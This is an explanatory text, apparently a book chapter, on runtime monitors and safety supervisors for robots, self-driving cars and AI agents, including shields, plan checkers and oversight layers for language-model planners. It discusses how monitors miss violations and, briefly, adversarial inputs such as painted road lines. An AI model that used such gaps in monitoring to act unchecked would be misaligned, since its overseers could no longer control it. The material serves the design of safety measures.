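Monitors that can only halt a program are easy to combine, because several of them watching the same program together enforce all their rules. When monitors can order different actions, their orders can conflict, as with the car that must brake and the car that must speed up.

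### Suppressing, delaying and inserting events

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can edit the sequence of events. In 2009 Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker used edit automata to model monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They proved that such monitors can enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can, and also some rules that are not safety properties.

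For example, suppose a rule requires a seller to deliver after every payment. A halting monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else after being paid, but it cannot make the seller deliver. An editing monitor holds back the payment until the delivery arrives, then lets both through. If the delivery never arrives, the payment never takes effect and the rule still holds. Roughly, this method works for rules under which a correct run keeps returning to points where every obligation so far has been met.

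Delaying commands suits software transactions, because a database can keep a payment pending without anyone noticing. A monitor can rarely delay physical actions this way. It cannot hold back "lift" until the robot has put the crate on the shelf, because the robot must lift the crate first. It can delay the crate's release, because the gripper can stay closed until the confirmation comes. Even then, the monitor should discard the old command if the arm has moved in the meantime.

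Some systems, such as steering controllers and traffic lights, must produce an output at every step, and even "no change" is an output with consequences. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) call these reactive systems in *Shield Synthesis*. Their monitor cannot halt the system, or add or remove time steps, and it must correct a wrong output immediately, without knowing what will come next.

### Shields

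Bloem and colleagues propose a shield, a component that reads a controller's inputs and outputs and replaces an output only when the rules require it. It is similar to the safety filters that adjust a vehicle's acceleration, but is meant for systems with separate steps and discrete outputs. A tool generates the shield from the rules alone, so the shield, like SMOF's rules, remains valid when the controller changes. Engineers can also use it with a component bought from another company, even though they cannot see the component's code.

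Their main example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road, each with a red or green light. A sensor reports approaching emergency vehicles. The shield enforces three rules:

1. The two lights are never both green.
2. If an emergency vehicle is approaching, both lights are red.
3. Green never passes directly from one road to the other. Both lights must be red in between.

The shield can enforce the first two rules without memory, by turning both lights red for an emergency vehicle and turning the farm road's light red if both are green. The third rule depends on the previous output, so the shield contains an automaton with three states: highway green, farm road green and both red.

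Bloem and colleagues planted two bugs in a traffic-light controller. In rare circumstances it switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway, and for an emergency vehicle it turned only the highway's light red. A shortened version of their test run shows the corrections.

| Step | Emergency vehicle | Controller's output (highway / farm road) | Shield's output (highway / farm road) |
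|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Red / green | Red / green |
| 2 | No | Green / red | **Red / red** |
| 3 | No | Green / red | Green / red |
| 4 | No | Red / red | Red / red |
| 5 | Yes | Red / green | **Red / red** |

At step 2 the shield could also have left the farm road green without breaking any of the three rules. But it would then have had to correct the controller's next output, green for the highway, as well, whereas with both lights red it only has to make one correction.

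At step 2, the controller should have produced either red/red or red/green, and there is no way to tell which one its faulty output replaced. After correcting that output, the shield therefore keeps both possibilities open and counts a new violation only if the next output fits neither. At step 3, green for the highway would be correct after red/red, so the shield lets it pass.

When a violation becomes unavoidable, the shield may differ from the controller for at most k steps in a row, including the current one. If the controller makes another mistake while the shield is still recovering, the shield enters a fail-safe mode. It still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its output close to the controller's, and it might keep both lights red permanently. The design assumes that violations are rare, which is reasonable for a controller with an occasional bug but less so for one that has broken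 down. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant that restarts the count after each new violation instead of entering the fail-safe mode.

The tool finds a shield by solving a game. The opponent chooses the inputs and the controller's outputs, and the shield chooses the final outputs. The shield loses if a rule is broken or if it changes the controller's output when it is not allowed to. A strategy that never loses becomes the shield. Like a monitor that acts at the edge of the recoverable set, the shield must step in before a violation, at the last output where it can still guarantee that the rules will hold whatever inputs follow.

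The tool tries k = 1 first and increases k if no strategy exists. For some rules, no k is large enough. For example, suppose a machine must run forever in mode A or forever in mode B, and its controller's first output belongs to neither. If the shield chooses A, the controller may settle on B, and the shield will then have to override it forever because of one mistake.

For the traffic light, the tool produced a shield with k = 1 in a fraction of a second. Bloem and colleagues also tried it on nine sets of rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which device may use a shared connection. It found shields for six sets, the slowest in about four minutes, and ran for over an hour on the other three without finding an answer. They expect this limitation to matter little in practice, since the critical rules of a system are usually few and simple.

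A planted bug made the arbiter miscount the parts of a transfer and start the next transfer too early. The shield blocked the start but did not notify the arbiter, which carried on as if the transfer had begun and sent no new start signal until that transfer would have ended. A robot's planner could make the same mistake, for instance by sending the robot to its next job after a monitor has blocked the release of a crate without reporting it.

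A shield also guarantees only what the rules state. A single step with both lights red satisfies the third traffic rule. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, cars from the farm road will still be in the crossing when the highway turns green, so the engineer has to require more red steps.

### A request checker between the planner and the robot

In an autonomous robot, the natural place to check the order of commands is between the layer that makes decisions and the modules that carry them out. *Dependable execution control for autonomous robots* (Py and Ingrand, 2004) presents the request checker in the LAAS architecture, which works there. According to Masson, it can interrupt functions already running as well as block erroneous requests.

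The checker, called R2C for "requests and replies checker", monitors the requests sent down to the modules and the replies each module sends when its function ends or fails. It uses these messages to track which functions are active and how earlier ones ended. It compares each new request with a model of the situations in which that request is valid.

For the warehouse robot, the model might allow driving only if the arm's last completed movement was to fold and the position estimate is working. If the planner requests driving with the arm still extended, the checker rejects the request. If the position estimate fails while the robot is driving, there is no new request to reject, so the checker has to interrupt the driving function. It also has to report both decisions to the planner, or the planner will get out of sync with the robot, as the bus arbiter did with its shield.

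The check has to be fast, because the modules work under strict time limits. The LAAS engineers wrote the constraints in a special language and compiled them into an ordered binary decision diagram. This is a network of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, such as "is the arm folded?" and "is the robot driving?". The checker follows one path through it and evaluates each question at most once, so engineers can calculate the longest time a decision will take. Combining the constraints takes a lot of computation, so they do this before the robot starts.

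Later work in the same tradition generates more of this layer automatically. Masson cites a 2009 project that synthesized the monitor from a formal description, much as tools synthesize shields. *ProSkill* (Ingrand, 2024) proposes a language for programming the skills a robot uses to carry out a plan, including how it recovers from local failures and reacts to outside events. Every program corresponds to exactly one formal model, so the model does not become outdated when someone changes the robot's software, as a separately written checker's model can.

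A request checker compares requests, one at a time, with what has already happened. It can stop the robot from driving with its arm extended, but a plan made up entirely of valid requests may still lead to a dangerous situation.

### Rules about what a camera sees

The automata above need clear events such as "confirm", but a robot that works from camera images may have no sensor that produces them. Engineers could train a separate detector for each event, but every new rule might need a new detector. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained neural network computes from images. Images of similar scenes tend to have embeddings that lie close together.

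An engineer defines a condition such as "the gripper is not holding the object" by supplying a few reference images that show it. The monitor computes the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest reference embedding, and the condition holds if that distance is at most a threshold ε. In one example, ε is 0.409 and four successive images are at distances 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The condition holds for the first three images and fails for the fourth, in which the robot has grasped the object.

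Ordinary temporal operators then combine these conditions. With F meaning "now or at some later moment", as in SMOF's formulas, the rule that the robot must reach A and afterwards B is

F(A ∧ F B)

where A and B are now conditions on images. The monitor raises an alert when the run stops satisfying its rule, but Kapoor and colleagues do not connect it to an intervention.

They first tested the method on 100 simulated runs of a small vehicle whose true position was known. For reaching or avoiding places, the monitor agreed with the truth in over 96 percent of cases. Even a poor monitor can have high agreement when the condition is rarely true, so they also report an F1 score of between 0.80 and 0.85, which combines precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of real cases detected). For the rule "A, then B", the monitor was right about every run.

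On three simulated tasks for robot arms, the average F1 score was 0.817, compared with 0.790 and 0.751 for two other methods based on embeddings. The score was 0.961 for picking up and placing an object but only 0.593 for sorting blocks by colour, which was hard for every method.

The last test used recordings of real robot arms. The monitor reached an F1 score of 0.813 and identified the correct order of phases in four of five recordings. It failed on the other, where different phases looked alike to the network. Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, scored 0.390 on the same recordings. This comparison is weak evidence about such models in general, since Kapoor and colleagues used a small version from 2024 and only five recordings.

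The choice of ε has a direct effect on safety. One option is the value that gives the best F1 score on labelled recordings. The other, conformal calibration, limits how often the monitor misses a condition that is really present. For each recording, the engineer finds the largest distance at which the condition was true, then sorts these distances and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

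where n is the number of recordings, α is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 recordings and an error rate of 10 percent, k is 18, so ε is the second-largest distance. A new run then has at least a 90 percent chance that the monitor will recognise the condition in every image where it is true, provided that the new run comes from the same kind of situation as the recordings. In the vehicle test, this raised recall for reaching a place from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

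Missing fewer cases is safer when the condition describes a danger, but more dangerous when the condition gives permission. For example, if the condition is "the shelf is supporting the crate", a larger ε makes the monitor accept more doubtful images as confirmation, so the automaton lets the gripper open too early. For this rule, the engineer should therefore calibrate the monitor to detect the opposite condition, "the crate is not yet supported", and permit the release only when the monitor no longer detects it.

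## Monitoring a system that makes its own plans

Suppose the warehouse robot is told to put away twelve crates before the evening shift. Its planner decides where each crate goes, in what order and by which route. Monitoring this planner involves several difficulties that monitoring the speed controller does not.

| | Automatic controller | Deliberative system | Consequence for the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
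| Correct output | One command for each input | Many acceptable plans | It has no expected plan to compare with |
| Surroundings | Mostly known in advance | Open and changing | Its designers cannot list every danger |
| Tasks | One | Many, some of them new | It must leave more kinds of behaviour possible |
| Design faults | In the control law, its constants or the code | Also in goals, planning models and heuristics | It needs rules about results as well as motion |
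| Delay before harm | Often seconds | Minutes, hours or longer | It has to look far ahead or check the plan itself |
| Cost of stopping | Often low | High if the system is far from help | It may need a way back as well as a brake |

An engineer can check a speed controller by running a copy of its control law and comparing the commands. A difference between the outputs of two planners, however, does not prove a fault, because both plans may be correct. For example, one planner might send a robot to the loading dock through aisle 3 and the other through aisle 5.

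Planners also add new places where design faults can go unnoticed. A planner works from a model that lists what each action requires, how long it takes and what it changes. It searches the possible plans using heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look first. If the model allows 20 seconds for lifting a crate when the arm needs 60, the planner will produce a schedule that fits the model but that the arm can't keep. The goal may also be wrong, for instance because an operator typed the wrong bay number. *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems* makes the general point that the decision-making mechanisms that let robots carry out complex missions in uncertain surroundings also raise new doubts about their dependability.

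In open surroundings the sources of danger are so varied that, according to Masson, a monitor needs a large number of rules. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, consider it impossible to define every hazardous event in advance. They would have the car estimate its risk while driving and keep it below a limit:

R(m, Δt) < R_max

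Here m is the traffic scene the car has observed, Δt is how far ahead it looks, and R_max is the highest acceptable risk. An estimate like this can cover situations that nobody listed, but Törngren and colleagues leave the choice of the function R to future work.

They also warn that simply stopping can be risky, for example in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. When a machine stops in a remote place, somebody has to go and fetch it.

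### Where a physical rule is enough

An engineer might object that most of this is irrelevant, because hitting a wall is equally dangerous whatever planned the route. A monitor can work out when to brake from the vehicle's speed, braking ability and distance from the wall, without any information about the planner. SMOF relies on the same idea when it leaves the main controller out of its model.

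For collisions and speed limits, the objection is right. Masson describes a second accident with the model of security robot that drove into a toddler. In 2017, one that was patrolling office buildings in Washington, D.C., fell down a flight of stairs into a fountain and was destroyed. A sensor that detects drops and a rule against driving over them would work the same way whether the robot had planned a bad route, misread its map or skidded. Such a rule works because the monitor can measure a sign of the danger while braking still helps.

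Suppose a robot that inspects pumps in a mine can travel 10 kilometres on one charge, and its operators want it to keep 1 kilometre in reserve. The planner sends it to a pump 6 kilometres from the entrance. Nothing on the route will trigger a collision monitor, but the robot will run out of charge on the way back, 2 kilometres from the entrance.

A physical rule can prevent this. The monitor could require that the remaining range always exceed the distance to the entrance by at least 1 kilometre. After x kilometres, this means

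10 − x ≥ x + 1

so the robot has to turn round at 4.5 kilometres. The rule does not mention the planner. But braking at that point would only strand the robot deep in the mine, so the monitor has to bring it back, which takes a map and a working navigation system. The robot will also have driven 9 kilometres for nothing. Someone who looked at the plan at the entrance would need only one sum, 6 + 6 + 1 = 13, to see that the robot should not set out.

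Other dangers don't show in the robot's motion. Suppose the warehouse planner puts a crate of bleach and a crate of acid in the same bay, where leaks from the two could mix and give off chlorine gas. The robot drives slowly, hits nothing, and releases each crate only after the shelf has taken its weight. A physical rule about what may share a bay would work. The monitor still wouldn't need data on who chose the action, but it would need data on the task, including what each crate contains and where the earlier ones went.

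### Predicting whether a mission can still succeed

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) measured how much less effective a monitor is when it ignores the task. In a highway simulator, Tsai and Hariri gave a car a mission with required checkpoints, restricted regions to avoid, a goal and a limited fuel budget. They put faults into the planner's high-level commands. Some made the car reach a checkpoint late or skip it, some sent it towards a restricted region, and some caused delays that used up the budget. The car could fail in any of these ways while still driving in an orderly way.

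They ran 108 drives with each monitor, using the same traffic, layouts and faults.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Drives entering a restricted region | Fallbacks per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Prediction of driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Current mission state | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
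| Prediction of driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The Simplex monitor responded to collision risks but had no information about checkpoints, regions or fuel, which is why its detection score was zero. Comparing the last two monitors is more informative because both had information about the mission. The one that checked only the current state detected many faults and triggered the fallback about 30 times per drive, yet the car completed no more missions than it did without a monitor. Often, the monitor detected a problem only after the car could no longer finish the mission.

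The predicting monitor tests each command before the car carries it out:

1. Take the car's current state, its progress through the mission and the planner's new command.
2. Predict the car's state one step later if it follows that command.
3. Update the mission progress to match.
4. Reject the command if the predicted state is unsafe for driving or the car can no longer complete the mission. Use the fallback instead.
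5. Otherwise, predict another step under the same command, up to a horizon of H steps.
6. Accept the command if every prediction passes.

Driving safety here means enough distance from other vehicles, enough time before a possible collision and enough room at the edge of the road. With S_p for the states that meet these conditions and S_m for those from which the mission is still possible, the monitor accepts a command only if

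(x_k, z_k) is in both S_p and S_m, for k = 1, …, H

where x_k is the predicted state of the car after k steps and z_k its predicted progress.

A monitor with a longer prediction horizon can reject a faulty command earlier. Suppose a car has fuel for 10 kilometres more than its mission needs, and a faulty command wastes 3 kilometres' worth at every step. A monitor that looks one step ahead predicts 7 kilometres to spare and accepts the command. It accepts twice more and rejects the command only when 1 kilometre's worth of spare fuel is left. A monitor that looks four steps ahead predicts a shortage of 2 kilometres at the start, so it rejects the command while the car still has all its spare fuel to recover with.

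In the simulations, with a horizon of one step, the car completed 52 percent of its missions and used the fallback about 17 times per drive. With a horizon of four steps, it completed 72 percent and used the fallback about 5 times. Horizons of six or eight steps made almost no further difference. A monitor that acts earlier can therefore interfere less overall, because it avoids the long series of corrections that a late one needs.

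Prediction can also lead a monitor to reject good commands. In drives without faults, Tsai and Hariri found that the monitor wrongly rejected 1 percent of feasible commands when predicting one step ahead, 8 percent at four steps, 11 percent at six and 2 percent at eight. The irregular pattern probably reflects a small sample. The mission success rates in this test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six drives per setting.

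Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 drives that failed despite the predicting monitor. The fallback came on in all 30, but it could only follow the lane and slow down, so it could not return a car to a checkpoint it had passed. In 24 of the drives, the failure was one of driving safety, which the monitor was also predicting. Dense traffic was a factor in 21. Detection was late or missing in only 9, so a better fallback would probably help more than a better detector.

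The study was also limited to simulation, and its monitor had the exact mission rules used to judge whether a drive succeeded. A real monitor might have an outdated map of the restricted regions or a poor estimate of the fuel. Missing a checkpoint is usually a failure of service rather than a danger, so most of the gain from 44 to 73 percent is in reliability. The gain also improves safety when the mission itself protects people, such as when the vehicle carries a patient or the restricted region is a work site.

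One small test supports part of the objection about physical rules. Tsai and Hariri replaced their rule-based planner with a neural network that had learned to drive in the simulator but had no training for these missions. In 36 drives with each arrangement, the network completed 28 percent of missions alone, 25 percent with a Simplex monitor and 75 percent with the mission monitor. The mission monitor did about as well with the network as with the original planner.

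### Checking a plan before the robot starts

Tsai and Hariri's monitor checks one command at a time, on the assumption that the car will keep following it. If the planner produces a complete plan, a monitor can check every step before the robot moves. Starting from the current state, it checks that the first action's requirements are met, predicts the resulting state, and tests that state against the safety constraints. It repeats this for each following action until it reaches the end of the plan or finds a violation.

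In the warehouse, for example, the plan checker would record that bay 4 contains bleach after the second action, then find that the ninth action puts acid in the same bay. It would catch this while the acid was still in storage. A request checker that kept a record of earlier placements would also catch it, but only once the robot was at bay 4 holding the acid.

The order of an agent's actions matters as well as the actions themselves. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from engineering design. After an AI agent changes the shape of a part, it has to rebuild the mesh (the grid of small cells a simulation uses for its calculations) before it runs the simulation. Each action is permissible on its own, but if the agent runs the simulation first, the program will still produce a tidy result for the old shape.

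Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are up to 10²⁰ sequences, so a planner cannot try them all and needs heuristics. The checker only has to follow one sequence through 20 states. It can therefore be a small program that engineers may be able to verify, even when they cannot verify the planner.

The checker needs its own model of what the actions do. If it uses the planner's model, and that model overstates the mine robot's range as 15 kilometres on a charge, both programs will approve the trip to the distant pump. A plan such as "Drive to bay 4" also doesn't specify the exact path or speed, so the robot still needs a monitor for collisions. Each time the planner revises the plan, the checker has to check the new version, which in traffic may happen several times a second.

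For cars, Törngren and colleagues propose a supervisor that regularly receives the main driving system's intended path for the next few moments, along with nearby objects and their expected movements. The supervisor checks the scene for danger and compares the intended path with the one the car actually follows. A growing gap between the two suggests a fault, even if the car is not yet close to anything.

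If another driver swerves, for example, the main system should carry out a safety manoeuvre, and the supervisor takes over only if that manoeuvre does not start or goes wrong. The supervisor keeps its own escape manoeuvre ready and uses some sensors of its own, so it does not depend entirely on the main system's data. This division spares passengers from two systems reacting to the same event, but it delays the supervisor, which has to wait long enough to see whether the main system is acting. Törngren and colleagues had not built or tested the design, and they found it hard to formulate constraints that would cover all the relevant dangers.

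### Using more than one planner

If engineers cannot remove every fault from a robot's planning model, they can give the robot a second, different model. Lussier, Gallien and colleagues (2007) proposed this as a way to tolerate development faults in planning models and heuristics, built it into an existing robot architecture and tested it by fault injection.

Majority voting, described earlier for computers that calculate one command, is of little use with planners because two good plans may have no step in common. Törngren and colleagues raise the same problem for self-driving cars, where if two different driving systems disagree, something has to decide which one to follow. With planners, the robot therefore follows one plan at a time, and a separate check has to detect whether that plan is bad.

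A monitor can detect a planning failure at several points. The planner may exceed its time limit without producing a plan. A checker may find a violation in the finished plan. During execution, an action may fail or take far longer than the model predicted. Or the robot may complete the plan and find that it has not reached one of its goals. Each check covers cases that the others miss. For example, a time limit catches a heuristic that leads the search into a dead end, but it does not catch a bad plan that the planner produces quickly from a wrong model.

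*Fault tolerant planning* describes a system with four complementary mechanisms for detecting planning errors. When one detects an error, the robot recovers using a different planning model. In the warehouse, one model might describe the floor as a network of aisles and the other as a grid of squares. If an engineer left an aisle out of the first model, the second would still include the squares for that aisle unless the engineer made a separate mistake.

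To test the system, the researchers inserted faults into the planning models, for example by deleting an action's requirement or changing its duration, and ran the real robot software on simulated hardware. The mechanisms greatly improved reliability with no significant effect on performance. This is encouraging, but inserted faults may be easier to detect than the ones designers make without noticing, particularly if the same misunderstanding has shaped both models.

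A second planner mainly helps the robot finish its work. If neither planner's model includes the fact that bleach and acid react, both planners might put the crates together. The robot would then reach all its goals on time, and checks on deadlines, failed actions and unmet goals would find nothing wrong. A robot with diverse planners therefore still needs a plan checker with explicit safety constraints. Having two planners makes the checker less disruptive, because the robot can try the other one when the checker rejects a plan.

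### Watching the assumptions behind a verified plan

Even a mathematically verified plan is safe only if certain assumptions hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing these assumptions down as contracts. A contract has the form "if A holds, then G holds", where A covers the component's inputs and surroundings and G is the component's guaranteed behavior. A monitor can then check whether A holds while the system runs.

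Suppose two warehouse robots have to cross the same narrow passage, 6 metres long. The plan sends the first robot in at time zero and the second 15 seconds later. The proof that they never meet assumes that a robot in the passage moves at at least 0.6 metres per second, which gets the first robot out within 10 seconds.

If a slipping wheel limits the first robot to 0.3 metres per second, the robot will need 20 seconds and will have covered only 4.5 metres when the second robot is due to enter. A collision monitor on the second robot will not raise an alarm until the two are close together. A monitor that checks the speed assumption can raise one almost immediately, nearly 15 seconds before the second robot is due to enter, so the second robot can wait outside.

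Such an early warning will sometimes be unnecessary. At 0.5 metres per second, the first robot breaks the assumption but leaves the passage after 12 seconds, well before the second arrives. The proof no longer applies, but its conclusion is still true. The monitor can avoid a needless delay by repeating the calculation with the measured speed, if it can do so quickly enough while the robots are moving.

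Zheng and colleagues suggest that the response should depend on how serious the problem is. As uncertainty grows, the monitor might first narrow the permitted conditions, then block particular actions, and finally hand control to a verified fallback. The thresholds often have to come from tests. For example, if trials show that a robot's steering becomes unreliable on floors above a certain wetness, the monitor can use that value. Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold from testing is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

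A monitor cannot check every assumption. Some concern things that no sensor measures, such as a crack inside a wheel. Others concern the future, such as the assumption that nobody will close the passage in the next ten minutes. Still others would take too long to evaluate. Engineers can sometimes measure something related instead, such as vibration in the case of the cracked wheel, but then they have to justify the link between the two.

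### Planners built on foundation models

Many newer robots and software agents plan with a foundation model (a large neural network trained on very broad data), such as a language model. It can turn an instruction like "tidy the storeroom" into a list of actions even if no engineer has described the storeroom in advance. But it has no explicit planning model for engineers to inspect, and it may produce different plans for the same request.

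Zheng and colleagues would use such a planner as the main controller in a Simplex architecture, so that engineers don't have to verify the foundation model itself. Engineers still need the plan in a form that a program can check. For example, "Put the solvent somewhere out of the way" has to become an action with a named object and place, and a mistake in that translation could make the check worthless.

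A foundation model can also help write the monitor's rules. Zheng and colleagues treat these rules as proposals that an independent method must check before the monitor uses them. Otherwise the engineer would be relying on the same kind of system for both the monitored system and the monitor's rules. Their paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments with the complete design.

Several systems filter a plan before the robot acts. AutoRT, which coordinates groups of robots, uses a language model as a critic that rejects task proposals that conflict with a "robot constitution". RoboGuard uses two stages to check the plans of robots controlled by language models. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent.

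A filter runs only before the robot starts, so it cannot respond if a floor gets wet or a person enters the room afterwards. Qin and colleagues therefore add a layer that keeps monitoring after the robot starts. Each skill the agent can call on, such as grasping or driving, comes with a written declaration of its requirements, the permissions it needs, its risk level, the places where it may run and how to undo it. When the agent requests a skill, the layer can allow the request, modify it, deny it or refer it to a person. While the skill runs, the layer can pause it, stop it, reverse it or hand over control.

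In 1,000 simulated trials, this layer blocked 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. Filters modelled on AutoRT and RoboGuard were equally effective at that stage, but the layer did better when conditions changed during execution. The agent then carried on unsafely in 22.2 percent of cases with the layer, compared with every case without monitoring.

The second result depends heavily on a number that Qin and colleagues chose. Their simulated detectors noticed a violation with a set probability, which averaged 0.6 across the different environments, and the layer duly detected 61.3 percent of violations. The experiment shows how much a detector of that quality would help, and gives no evidence that anyone can build one. Repeated checks improve the odds. A detector with probability s of noticing a violation at each check has a probability of

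1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

of noticing it within k checks, which for s = 0.6 and three checks is about 94 percent. But this assumes that each check is a fresh chance. A detector that cannot recognise a wet floor will probably miss it three times in a row.

Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can reach the robot without passing through the layer, because the architecture has no other route. Their logs contain no exceptions. Even so, nearly 4 percent of unauthorised actions got through because the layer did not recognise that it should stop them.

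### Work with no safe controller to fall back on

Simplex needs a fallback controller, such as a program that brakes a car in its lane. Wang and colleagues study AI agents that edit design files, run simulations and update the official records that factories and suppliers work from. They point out that long-lived engineering work like this may not have a single safe controller to fall back on.

The main example is a metal plate that cools a battery. In the starting design, coolant flows through eight channels, each 1.5 millimetres wide. A simplified calculation gives a maximum temperature of 43.2 °C and a pressure drop of 98.15 kilopascals, both above the task's limits of 40 °C and 45 kilopascals. The agent proposes twelve channels of 1.6 millimetres, which would give 39.44 °C and 40.44 kilopascals.

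The new design meets both limits, but the work can still go wrong in ways that checking any single number would miss. The agent's plan might leave out the pressure check. The design program might report that it saved the file even though the channels are still 1.5 millimetres wide. Or a colleague might change the official design while the simulation is running, so that a correct result refers to an old version.

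It's hard to say what the equivalent of braking would be. If the monitor stops all work partway through, the project may be left with a new shape, an old mesh and conclusions that match neither. If it restores yesterday's files, it may bring back results that somebody has since found to be wrong. Handing the task to a simpler program would not help, because no simple program can finish the design.

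Wang and colleagues instead keep the agent's work separate from the official design until it has passed a series of checks. The monitor keeps two lists, V for confirmed violations and U for necessary facts that are still unknown. In outline, it decides as follows:

- If V contains anything, it rejects the change.
- If V is empty but U is not, it holds the change until someone supplies the missing facts.
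- If both are empty and the required positive evidence is present, it accepts the change.

The second rule prevents the agent from treating a missing simulation as a successful one. Just before a change takes effect, the monitor also checks that the official design is still the version the agent started from. An accepted result can become invalid later, so a change to the part's shape should reopen every conclusion that depended on the old shape.

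Holding a change is the closest equivalent here to a safe stop, and it works as long as the existing design is tolerable. If the old plate is already overheating in vehicles on the road, each day on hold prolongs the overheating, and a person has to weigh that against the risk of an unproven replacement.

No hazardous change entered the official design in 29 test cases of the prototype. Wang and colleagues say that this result measures agreement with their specification on a fixed set of cases and is not a probability of safety. Even 29 randomly chosen cases without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent. Their other tests exposed faults in the monitoring itself. In one, the list of mandatory checks omitted the width of the channels. In another, connecting software reported that two parts matched although the system already had a record of a mismatch.

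## What the monitor can observe, and learned perception

A monitor can enforce a rule about pedestrians only if it can detect pedestrians. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a car's emergency braking system, which should stop the car for a person but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, can show that something is 15 metres ahead but not whether it is a person. With lidar alone, the monitor would have to stop the car for everything, and the car would be little use in traffic. A camera image contains enough information to distinguish people from vehicles, but the computer receives it as a grid of colour values, and nobody knows how to write a simple rule that picks out the people. Engineers therefore train a neural network on labelled examples, and the monitor then depends on a component that they cannot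 verify.

The network's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. Many networks that sort images into classes compute a score z for each class and turn the scores into percentages with the softmax function:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n))

If the scores for pedestrian, car and road sign are 6, 2 and 1, the pedestrian gets 97.6 percent. But the percentages always add up to 100, even if the object is a dog and the network has no class for dogs. A high percentage means only that one score was well above the others.

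The runway robot could use a laser sensor to tell lamps from people by their height, but few dangers on a public road are as easy to tell apart.

### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a monitor for a self-driving car should be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive. A verifiable monitor is small and simple enough for engineers to prove it correct. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the main controller's action would be a safety risk. A sensitive monitor keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions.

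A monitor can have any two of these properties: verifiability, sensitivity and tolerance. A monitor that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. A monitor that is both tolerant and sensitive needs perception sophisticated enough to distinguish real dangers from harmless objects, and engineers can't verify such a monitor. Automatic emergency braking, which many cars already have, gives up some sensitivity, because it may brake too late to prevent a collision.

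Falling snow is a simple example of the conflict. Snowflakes reflect laser pulses, so in a snowstorm the lidar detects many points close to the car. If the monitor brakes only when at least 10 percent of the points are close, it will miss a motorcycle that covers 8 percent of the view. With a threshold of 1 percent, it would catch the motorcycle but keep braking for snow. An algorithm that filters out snowflakes would solve both problems, but it would add complicated code to the monitor.

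Jackson and colleagues propose leaving the filtering to the main controller and having the monitor check the result. Before each action, the controller must submit a certificate, a package of evidence that the action is safe. For driving straight ahead, the procedure is as follows:

1. The controller removes the reflections it attributes to snow and selects lidar points that show the lane is clear.
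2. It sends these points to the monitor with the proposed action. The lidar has digitally signed each point, so the controller can choose among real measurements but cannot invent any.
3. The monitor checks that every point is at least the car's stopping distance away, that the points span the whole width and height of the lane, and that the gaps between neighbouring points are small enough.
4. If any check fails, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

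Each point is evidence that the straight line from the lidar to that point was empty. If neighbouring points in a row are at most 10 centimetres apart, any obstacle wider than that and taller than the gaps between rows would have blocked at least one beam. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and discards the points on it, this leaves a hole in the evidence, so the monitor rejects the certificate.

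Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates despite the confetti and rejected those that left out the cables. They also proved the monitor's 32 lines of code correct by hand. The part of the controller that prepared the certificate had 2,162 lines, but only 98 of them were from outside two general-purpose libraries, so the ratio overstates the monitor's advantage. However, a controller that used a neural network for perception would be far harder to verify, and the monitor would not have to need more code.

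The certificate does not distinguish between kinds of obstacle. A paper bag and a fallen rock of the same size leave the same gap in the points, so the car stops for both. A tall, thin pole can fit between the points. The monitor may also stop the car on an empty road because a bug prevented the controller from assembling good evidence. The approach also needs a controller that can produce such a certificate, which a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may be unable to do.

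### How learned perception goes wrong

Where no certificate is possible, the monitor has to assess the network's answers another way. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish five kinds of threat among the inputs that can lead a perception network to a wrong answer.

| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
| Error on a familiar input | The network misses an ordinary pedestrian in good light |
| Novelty | A dog crosses the road, and the network has no class for dogs |
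| Covariate shift (the same content looks different) | Fog, darkness or a defective camera pixel |
| Semantic shift (a known class appears in an unusual form) | An overturned truck, or winter coats after training on summer images |
| Adversarial input | Someone paints black lines on the road so that the network detects a lane |

The best response depends on the threat. Software can remove some kinds of noise from an image, and a backup camera can replace a defective one, but neither helps with an overturned truck. Even a perfect image doesn't help with a novel object, because the right answer is not among the network's possible outputs, so the car has to respond without knowing what the object is.

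### Monitors inside and outside the network

Ferreira and colleagues divide monitors of learned perception into internal and external ones. An internal monitor is part of the network, which is designed to estimate how reliable its own answer is. An external monitor is a separate component that reads the network's inputs, internal activations (the values its artificial neurons compute) or outputs.

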